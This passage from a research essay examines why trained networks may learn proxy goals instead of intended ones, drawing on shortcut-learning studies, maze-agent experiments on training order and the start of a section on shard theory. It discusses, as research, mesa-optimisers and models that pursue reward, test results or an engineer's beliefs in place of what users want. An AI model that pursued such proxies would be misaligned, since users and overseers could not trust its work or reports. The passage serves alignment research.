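A third reason is that a network may learn to pursue a proxy before it can learn to pursue the base objective. Gradient descent improves each parameter given the current values of all the others, so it tends not to build a part that becomes useful only once several other parts exist. To pursue a proxy, a network needs some model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects the base objective, and this second model is of little use until the first one works. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, become aligned. They acknowledge that the argument assumes the network's computation divides neatly into these parts.

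Deep transformers, the architecture behind most language models, follow a similar pattern when they learn to predict. They typically learn relationships among a few inputs before relationships among many, according to work summarised in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). The mice that stopped going for the dish after longer training also fit this pattern, although a smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ would explain the change equally well.

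Hubinger and colleagues considered whether a developer could overcome this by searching for training situations that penalise each easier objective. They used an objective's length in bits as a measure of how easily training reaches it. If the base objective is $n$ bits long, there are $2^n - 1$ shorter binary descriptions, or about a million when $n$ is 20, so the number of potential rivals grows exponentially with $n$. The task may be easier than this growth suggests, because a single situation can count against many rivals at once. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about 20 situations would be enough to eliminate a million. The developer would still have to find situations that rule out so many rivals at a time.

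### Which features classifiers use

Training can leave open which property of an image a classifier will rely on, just as it can leave open which goal an agent will learn. Researchers call a property a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Classifiers are a better test than most agents of whether training favours simple properties, because they are quick to train and the competing properties are easy to control.

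In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues, to see which cue they used. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects each had a different label in training, the label a network gives a small blue triangle shows which cue it uses.

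They trained three quite different architectures, each from 10 random starting points, and all three relied overwhelmingly on colour. Two of them identified the other properties no better than chance. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the competing cues, size became the dominant cue.

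Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by training versions of ResNet20 of different sizes on that cue alone and finding the smallest that could learn it with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters failed to learn orientation fully. This ranking matched the order in which the ordinary ResNet20 used the cues. A random ranking of the four cues would match only one time in 24, so the result is suggestive, but it is a single ranking.

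Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones. They draw on earlier theoretical work which puts an upper limit on the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a given function $f$:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If solutions that use colour fill most of the space, training is more likely to end at one of them. Scimeca and colleagues tested this by taking networks that used a particular cue, disturbing their parameters and training them again. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while networks that had used other cues drifted towards colour. By this measure shape came ahead of size, the reverse of the order by complexity, so the two measures agree only roughly.

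A network may also learn a feature that has no visible effect on its answers. Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Their networks answered from the digit alone, and replacing the photograph made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the highest-ranked components of networks trained on this task and reports that the networks generally learn the photograph feature too. Even a correct prediction of which feature controls a network's answers can therefore miss other features it has learned.

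### When an easier feature beats a more accurate one

Scimeca and colleagues' cues were all equally accurate. In the example with the 95% proxy, whether the system learns a less accurate goal that is easier to compute depends on how much less accurate and how much easier it is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separately varying a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

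They generated inputs from two hidden features, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ spread the features over 100 input dimensions, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ determine how strongly each feature appears. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The researchers compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, which makes some use of the shortcut because the features are correlated. Networks relied on the shortcut more than this classifier did when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but appeared 64 times as strongly as the core feature, and the excess was greater in deeper networks.

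Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with two layers. A linear network showed no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU units, a common component that makes a network nonlinear, the direction of the bias depended on the sign of

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's availability and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, $\mu$ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less accurate feature has the larger product once it is about 1.24 times as available. The result relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. It does not tell us that a ratio of 1.24 would noticeably change a network's answers.

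This helps explain why the extra grids for the dish made mice more likely to seek it, since Hermann and colleagues count copying a feature as one way of making it more available. In photographs, the background may be more available because it is large. Networks they trained to classify birds relied on the background more than its accuracy as a predictor justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at classifying birds shown against misleading backgrounds.

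A shortcut can also gain influence simply by being common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used a mathematical approximation, the neural tangent kernel, that divides what a network learns into separate directions. The remaining error in direction $i$ shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is larger for directions the network learns faster. If one direction has ten times the $\lambda$ of another, its error will have fallen by more than 99% when the other's has fallen by only about 39%. Lim and colleagues showed that, in a linear network, features shared by large groups of training examples have larger values of $\lambda$.

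The shortcut's advantage can outlast training. In a simple version of their model, the final weight on a group's feature is

$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ the strength of its feature and $\sigma^2$ the variation within groups. Suppose the strength is 1 and the variation is 0.1. A group with 45% of the data then gets a weight of about 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If there were almost no variation within groups, the weights would be nearly equal. Lim and colleagues therefore found a bias in linear networks where Hermann and colleagues found none, but the two results are compatible, because one concerns how common a feature is and the other how strongly it appears.

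### How much evidence overcomes an easier feature

If we can measure how much easier one feature is to learn than another, we may be able to predict how many distinguishing examples a developer will need. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, using language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and training them further on a narrow task (fine-tuning).

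They measured a feature's extractability by its minimum description length. They repeatedly trained a classifier to detect the feature, using more examples each time, and added up the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. A feature the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. They then divided the shortcut's description length by the intended feature's to get the intended feature's relative extractability.

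In an artificial task, a network could take a shortcut by checking whether a sequence of numbers contained a 2. In one version, the intended feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about equally easy to detect. The network made no errors on examples that distinguished the two features once these made up 0.1% of the training data. In another version, the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which is much harder to detect and had a description length more than a thousand times as great. The network then kept relying on the shortcut even when distinguishing examples were common.

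Lovering and colleagues then built 20 datasets in which models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. In one, the intended feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was that certain words appeared at the start. For each dataset, they varied the share of training examples that distinguished the intended feature from the shortcut, and found the smallest share at which a model performed almost perfectly. This share tended to be lower when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for the model BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it even if no training example distinguished the two.

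In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how an agent acquires a goal. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing film reviews in a positive tone when a target feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. To do well where only the shortcut was present, GPT-2 needed distinguishing examples to make up 1% of its training data in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in one based on the review's score, and 50% in one based on counting spaces. GPT-2 needed more distinguishing examples when the target feature was harder to extract.

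On most of the tasks, adding examples that distinguished the target feature from the shortcut did not reliably teach GPT-2 to respond correctly when the target feature appeared alone. With many of these examples in the space-counting task, it may have learned to give the negative answer every time. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy, and they tested only one shortcut at a time. Their evidence therefore supports using extractability to predict which shortcuts will be hard to remove, more than to predict what will replace them.

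Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for the amount of data required. They treat a learner as choosing the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. The first term matters most when data are scarce. As $N$ grows, accuracy matters more, and the learner should switch from the shortcut to the intended feature at

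$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

Suppose the shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and requires 0.3 extra bits per example, while the intended feature takes 4,000 bits and requires 0.1. The learner switches to the intended feature at 15,000 examples, where saving 0.2 bits per example makes up for the 3,000 additional bits of description. If no training example distinguishes the two features, the intended feature saves no bits per example, and no amount of data will cause a switch.

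More data can also cause a switch away from the intended feature. Suppose a third model takes 20,000 bits to describe but needs only 0.02 extra bits per example, because it identifies each example's source and uses correlations specific to that source. Beyond 200,000 examples, it is favoured over the intended feature and may then fail on examples from new sources. Marty and colleagues tested this reasoning on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. On this account, a preference for simplicity can favour a simpler proxy, but it can also protect the intended feature from a more complicated one.

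A more compact network has not necessarily learned a cruder shortcut, because a network can save space in many ways without replacing the intended feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates both to more compressible networks and to less reliance on spurious correlations.

### Simple for which network?

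The main objection to all these predictions is that a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A network's "language" is whatever its architecture and earlier training make easy to represent, so "go right" is simple for a network that already tracks direction, and "reach the coin" is simple for one that already detects coins. In theory, description lengths in any two general programming languages differ by at most a constant, whatever is being described. But that constant may be larger than the difference in length between two goals' descriptions, in which case the two languages can rank the goals in opposite orders.

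The experiments confirm that the network affects the bias. Hermann and colleagues changed the degree of bias by altering only a network's depth or nonlinear units. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found a bias towards simple functions even in untrained networks with random weights, and attributed it to components such as ReLU. Marty and colleagues likewise note that a model's description length depends on the learner, which may have prior knowledge of the task built in.

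Researchers have measured simplicity in several ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures based on how few dimensions of the input a network uses and how straight its decision boundaries are, and proposes a new one based on frequency. If these measures disagree, a forecaster could pick whichever fits the result. If a feature is called simple because the network learned it, the theory becomes true by definition and can't predict what a network will learn.

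I think the objection shows that a forecaster must measure simplicity for a particular kind of network, but not that simplicity is arbitrary. Scimeca and colleagues found much the same ranking of cues in three architectures. They estimated complexity by training on each cue separately, so their estimates did not depend on which cues the networks favoured when several were available. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares how much accuracy two image models lose when features are corrupted, across 5,000 combinations of feature and class. The losses had a correlation of 0.724, so one model's losses account for about half the variation in the other's. Even so, I would be surprised if simplicity were entirely specific to each network. Similar results across image models do not guarantee similar results for goals, which can involve much more abstract concepts.

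### Measuring simplicity before training

A useful forecast must be made before training. One approach is to examine the randomly initialised network. Hermann and colleagues recount a finding by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) that, when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks typically came to represent the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network. Another approach is to use the kernel that Lim and colleagues used, since it is fixed from the start in an infinitely wide network. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels can change during training.

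Lovering and colleagues made their measurements after pretraining and before fine-tuning, which is when a developer of a language model would need them. In a different setting, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021), in *What they do when in doubt*, also found description length to be a sensitive measure of networks' inductive biases. But probing, which means training a classifier to detect a feature in a network's representations, has been extensively criticised and can give paradoxical results, according to *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021). Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model in a way that makes a feature more extractable, then checking whether less evidence is enough for the model to adopt that feature.

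A more serious limitation is that these methods compare only features that somebody has already thought of. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks used ethnicity most and age least, but none of the three fully explained their accuracy in training. The researchers suspected that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled, which a forecaster would have missed even with perfect measurements of the other three.

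Measuring goals is even harder. To estimate the description length of "what the user wants", a researcher needs examples reliably labelled with what users want, including cases where this differs from what they would approve of. Even in simple mazes, a forecaster would have to measure how salient different shapes and colours are to an agent before predicting which object it will seek.

### What pretraining changes

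Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument is strongest for a network that starts with no concepts and would have to build a complicated one to represent the intended goal. But before reinforcement learning begins, a large language model has already learned to predict text in which people discuss their intentions, give instructions and explain how they will judge the results. It may therefore already represent what a user wants, and adopting this as a goal could require little more than connecting that concept to its choice of actions.

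Experiments on language support part of this idea. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) summarises research which found that pretraining on large amounts of text gives models such as BERT a preference for rules based on sentence structure. Such rules look complicated when written out for a network that knows nothing about grammar, but pretraining can make them easy enough to learn that the model favours them over rules based on superficial features. Similarly, when pretraining had made the intended feature easy to extract, models trained on Lovering and colleagues' datasets needed little or no evidence distinguishing it from the proxy.

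Pretraining makes proxies easier to represent, as well as the intended goal. A model that can represent what users want can probably also represent tests, grades, approval and reward. The system that judges computer code, for example, may start with a concept of working code and an equally accessible concept of what the engineer will believe. Lovering and colleagues found that how easily a model could extract one feature relative to another usually predicted its behaviour better than how easily it could extract either feature alone. We therefore cannot conclude that a model will learn the intended goal just because it can represent that goal. We would also need to know that the intended goal is easier to use than its rivals, or that training contains enough correctly rewarded situations to make up for its being harder to use.

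A model may also understand what "do what the user wants" means and still need a lot of reasoning to apply it to an ambiguous request. Checking whether a program passes the supplied tests is quicker. Pretraining can therefore weaken the argument that training favours proxies because they are shorter to describe, while leaving largely intact the argument that it favours them because they are faster to compute. This suggests that the proxies to watch for in pretrained models are more often convenient checks that usually agree with a goal the model understands than crude substitutes for concepts it lacks.

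That prediction remains mostly untested. Cruz and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and features such as individual words and the number of spaces. A closer test would measure how readily a pretrained model distinguishes what a user wants from what will earn reward, and use the result to predict how many situations in which the two differ reinforcement learning will need. Training the model would then show whether the prediction was right.

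## How the order of training shapes learned goals

Pretraining changes which goals are easy to learn because a network begins each stage of training with the weights produced by the earlier stages. The order of the stages could therefore affect the final goal even if their content stays the same. Brown and Young designed their maze experiments to measure such effects and test whether a developer could predict them.

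Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid, with walls on about a fifth of the squares. The agent saw the maze as a small colour image, earned 1 for reaching the target object and lost 0.1 on every other step. The 12 targets combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black target. This produced 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with distractors (extra objects that earned no reward), for a total of 298. The tests used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no target had.

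An agent trained in mazes where the only object was a red cross could succeed by seeking either red objects or crosses. Its later choice between a blue cross and a red ring therefore depended on the network's inductive bias, its earlier training and chance.

### Which features the agents came to value

Brown and Young fitted scores for the objects to an agent's choices. They then estimated how much the agent valued a feature, such as being red, by averaging the scores of all the objects with that feature.

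Among the one-stage agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the rule failed for some targets. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A forecaster who knew only the rule would have been wrong about the red-diamond agent.

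Scimeca and colleagues found nearly the opposite in image classifiers, which relied overwhelmingly on colour when colour and shape were equally predictive. Brown and Young note that their own result agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But one of Scimeca and colleagues' networks was also convolutional, so network type cannot fully explain the difference. The images and the task also differed. It seems that a forecaster has to measure each feature's salience in the setting of interest rather than take a ranking from another experiment.

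Training on one feature also changed how much agents valued others, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. For example, in the model they fitted to the agents' choices, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which were never a target for any agent, and lowers the value of rings. Each object was only 16 pixels wide, so a diamond and a circle may have looked similar to the network.

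### Old values persist and can inhibit new ones

The second stage of training did not simply replace the goal from the first, so a developer needs to think about more than the last stage. After training on a blue diamond and then on a cross, an agent valued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was a general pattern, Brown and Young looked at features that appeared only in the first target. They compared agents trained with such a feature to agents whose training was identical except that another feature took its place. The agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first target, even though the second stage had given no reward for it.

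When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the second target's other feature. One agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. It came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

A likely explanation is that an agent that already heads for red objects will find most red crosses without learning anything about crosses, so it has little more reward to gain. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the target changed and then recovered quickly, but in some histories it did not drop at all, because the new target had a feature the agent already pursued.

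Another possibility is that the first stage made the network worse at learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which impairs their later learning. In one experiment, an affected agent collected data good enough to learn from but could not use them. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that newer work attributes the problem less to overfitting and more to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding.

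However, general damage of this kind would not explain the main comparison in the mazes, because the agents that learned little about crosses and those that learned more had both been through a first stage of training. The two groups differed in whether the first target shared a feature with the second.

So the order of the stages also matters. When the two targets shared a feature, agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came second than if it came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the targets had nothing in common.

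### A model of how values change

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change these variables.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. If $w$ is the list of latent variables, the value of the object is

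$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

Here $S$ is the saliency matrix, a table of fixed numbers that determines how strongly each latent variable affects the value of each feature. A larger number on the diagonal makes the corresponding feature's value grow faster in training. The numbers off the diagonal let training on one feature change the value of another. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross.

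In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$\Pi(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 represents reaching neither object, an outcome with a value of zero.

Next, the model needs a rule for how training changes $w$. With only the target in the maze, the probability of reaching it is $p=e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. If training simply maximised $p$, the target's value would keep rising forever. Brown and Young therefore have the simulated training maximise

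$$J=p+\tau h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The function $h$ is the entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to reach the target or miss it. A larger $\tau$ makes the agent pursue its target less reliably.

To find the direction in which $w$ moves, we can differentiate in three steps. Because $(1-p)/p=e^{-v}$,

$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=1+\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p}=1-\tau v.$$

The other two derivatives are $dp/dv=p(1-p)$ and $\nabla_w v=S^{T}\phi$, so

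$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi.$$

Throughout a stage, $w$ moves along the fixed direction $S^{T}\phi$, and it stops when $v=1/\tau$. The final latent variables must therefore have the form $w_0+\alpha S^{T}\phi$, where $w_0$ is their starting point. Setting the target's value to $1/\tau$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^{T}\phi\|^2}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

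The settings of $w$ that give the target a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Training moves $w$ along $S^{T}\phi$, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so $w$ ends at the nearest point on it. This is called a projection, and training in several stages projects $w$ onto one hyperplane after another. Each projection leaves unchanged anything about $w$ that doesn't affect the new target's value, which is why old values persist.

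The rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn associations, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

$$\Delta V=\alpha\beta(\lambda-\textstyle\sum V).$$

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the change in a cue's strength, $\Delta V$, depends on the gap between the maximum strength the outcome can support, $\lambda$, and the combined strength of all the cues present. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. If a tone already predicts food, the gap is almost zero when a light is added, so the animal learns little about the light. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes this explanation of the effect, which is called blocking. In the maze model, $1/\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$, and the value the agent's earlier training gives to the new target corresponds to the combined strength of the cues. Red corresponds to the tone and cross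 to the light.

### A red cross and then a red diamond

Suppose that $S$ is diagonal, with 1 for every colour and 2 for every shape, that the target value $1/\tau$ is 4, and that all the latent variables start at zero. For a red cross, $S^{T}\phi$ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is $1^2+2^2=5$. The target's value has to rise by 4, so the latent variables for red and cross become

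$$\tfrac45\times1=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac45\times2=1.6.$$

Multiplying by $S$ again gives feature values of 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross. Shape gets four times the value of colour because $S$ scales both how fast the latent variable moves and how much it contributes to the feature's value.

The second target is a red diamond. Its redness already gives it a value of 0.8, so its value has to rise by only 3.2. Red gains $3.2/5=0.64$ and reaches 1.44. Diamond gains four times as much and reaches 2.56. This stage has no crosses, so cross stays at 3.2.

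The agent now values a red diamond at exactly 4, as training required, but it values a blue cross at 3.2 and a blue diamond at 2.56. Given a choice between the two blue objects, it would go to the cross about 64% of the time, the diamond about 34% and neither about 3%. It still prefers crosses even though its most recent training was on a diamond.

The table compares this history with others under the same assumptions.

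| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.44 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Both targets, alternating many times | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

This example shows all three main findings. Cross keeps its value through the second stage, red gains value because both targets are red, and diamond reaches 2.56 instead of 3.20 because red already had value. Reversing the stages reverses the preference between blue crosses and blue diamonds. If the first target had been a blue cross, which shares no features with the red diamond, the order would have made no difference.

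The last row follows from a more general result. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models with enough parameters to fit each task in infinitely many ways. It shows that when such a model trains fully on one task after another, each stage moves the parameters to the nearest solution to the new task. For a task with a single example, the paper's formula for this step is the same as the one above, with $S^{T}\phi$ as the input and $1/\tau$ as the correct answer. If some solution fits every task, repeating the tasks in a cycle or in random order drives the error on all of them towards zero. In the example, a second round of training on both targets cuts the difference between cross and diamond from 0.64 to about 0.03.

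Repetition removes the effect of order here, but not the value of crosses. No stage ever penalises the agent for seeking them. A developer who wanted to remove that preference would need a distinguishing situation, such as a maze in which the target is a red diamond and a blue cross is present as a distractor. After the first stage, the model predicts that the agent would go to the blue cross 88% of the time and to the red diamond only 8%. With a distractor $d$ present, the latent variables move along

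$$(1-\Pi_g)\,S^{T}\phi_g-\Pi_d\,S^{T}\phi_d,$$

where $\Pi_g$ and $\Pi_d$ are the probabilities of reaching the target and the distractor. The two factors start at 0.92 and 0.88, so training lowers the value of the blue cross almost as strongly as it raises the value of the red diamond. It also pushes the value of blue below zero, and the agent may end up avoiding blue objects, which the developer never intended. As the agent chooses the distractor less often, the downward push fades, and crosses may keep some of their value.

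### How well the model predicts the agents

$S$ was unknown for the real agents, so Brown and Young chose the 57 numbers that made the model's predictions fit best: 55 for $S$, one for $\tau$ and one for the latent variables' starting value. They used the same 57 numbers for every agent and changed only the description of its training. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43, so the simulated agents reach a lone target about 81% of the time.

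The fitted $S$ also accounts for the exception in the one-stage agents. If the latent variables start from zero, $S$ implies that training on a red cross gives cross about twice the value of red, but training on a red diamond gives diamond about a fifth less value than red.

Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives to find out which of its parts matter. The loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

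| Model | Loss when fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.71% |
| Order-blind (treats all stages as simultaneous) | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.10% |
| Quadratic (values pairs of features, no feature confusion) | 0.161 | 0.201 | 85.61% |
| Diagonal $S$ (no feature confusion) | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.16% |
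| Memoryless (uses only the last stage) | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.28% |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The memoryless model did much worse than the models that used the training history, so a developer who looked only at the last stage of training would miss a lot. Feature confusion also mattered.

The third column may hold the most useful result for a forecaster. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than assuming equal odds would. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors also worked on agents trained with them, with a loss of 0.154. A developer might therefore be able to learn about long training histories from shorter, cheaper ones.

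No model that adds up feature values could have reached a loss of zero. Even when Brown and Young fitted separate feature values to each agent's own choices, the loss was 0.125. Taking 0.125 as the best possible loss, latent policy gradients achieved 89% of the possible improvement over predicting equal odds, and the order-blind model achieved 88%.

The 87.71% accuracy comes from testing a model on the same agents it was fitted to. This probably made little difference, since the loss rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when the researchers predicted training histories they had left out of the fitting. More importantly, accuracy fell to 79.03% when they excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object and compared only the two objects. This figure is probably fairer to compare with the 89.73% accuracy of scores fitted to each agent's own choices, because those scores also predicted which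 of two objects an agent would choose.

### How much of this is really about order

The main challenge to the idea that order shapes goals is that the order-blind model predicted preferences almost as well as the model that uses order. The order-blind model is given the targets an agent trained on, but not which came first. On histories left out of the fitting, its loss was 0.155, compared with 0.153 for the model that uses order, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Brown and Young accept that order explains a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

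The average may understate the effect of order where it matters. Order made a clear difference when the two targets shared exactly one feature, but only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had such targets. Another 48 had targets with nothing in common, and eight had the same target twice. Even for the 40 agents, the two models can make similar predictions. In the worked example, the order-blind model predicts that the agent will choose a blue cross and a blue diamond equally often, whereas the sequential model predicts 64% and 34%. Comparing the models on only those 40 agents would be a better test. The sequential model has a larger advantage when fitted only to one-stage agents, 0.185 against 0.202, which is some evidence that it describes the second stage more accurately.

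Experiments on other networks also suggest that training order matters but does not outweigh all other factors. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the networks' internal activity each feature explained.

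In networks trained by Lampinen and colleagues, an easy feature explained far more of the internal representations than a hard one did. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute the hard feature through different intermediate steps. Once the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, training on the hard feature first closed the gap. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise concludes that learning order does not fully explain why networks represent some features more strongly.

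These networks had no goals, and they answered equally well whatever the order. The experiment therefore shows that order can change a network's internal representations without changing its behaviour on the task. It does not show whether such a change would affect which goal a later stage of training produces. A feature that a network already represents strongly may be easier for later training to use, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test this on agents.

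### Limits of the maze results

Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many related histories partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but the related histories don't help much with individual cases, such as the agent that preferred red to diamonds.

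The model also assumes that an agent's values add up across features, so it would not fit an agent that sought red crosses but ignored other crosses and other red things. Kokotajlo's corner-seeking mouse is a similar exception, because whether it wants the cheese depends on where it is. Objects that combine one colour with one shape suit an additive model unusually well, but goals such as "do what the user wants" may not break down into features in a comparable way.

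Brown and Young estimated the latent variables by fitting the model to the agents' choices, and did not look for them inside the networks. The model could therefore predict behaviour well even if the networks worked quite differently. Brown and Young also point out that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and earlier values.

Developers of language models usually interleave many objectives after pretraining instead of finishing one before starting the next. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* notes that they do this partly to stop a model forgetting earlier objectives. If the linear analysis applied to language models, this mixing would reduce the effect of order among those objectives, but pretraining would still come first. Evidence on whether pretraining's influence lasts is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the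 effects of pretraining data persist in weakened form, while OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that similar effects tended to disappear after reasoning training.

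## Two theories of which motivations training reinforces

Brown and Young's model predicts choices between coloured shapes, but it doesn't cover motives such as pleasing a user, getting reward or gaining power. Two broader theories are meant to predict which motives reinforcement learning produces in more capable systems. Shard theory starts from what a network was computing when it received reward. The behavioural selection model works backwards from the behaviour that training selects to the computations that would produce it.

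### Shard theory

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others developed shard theory in 2022. Its central claim is that reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, so a learner's values should follow from the history of its rewards. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The taste triggers reward circuits in his brain, which strengthen whatever he was just computing, such as "red disc in view, so reach for it". If crying once brought a lollipop within reach, the reward also strengthens the computation that led him to cry, and the two link into a longer routine. A shard is a computation, or a linked group of them, that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour.

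A very small network shows how this works in reinforcement learning. Suppose it decides whether to approach an object by adding up weights for the features it detects. If $x_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight, the probability of approaching is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i x_i}}.$$

When the network approaches and receives a reward $R$, a standard learning rule (the policy gradient) changes each weight by

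$$\Delta w_i=\eta R\,(1-p)\,x_i,$$

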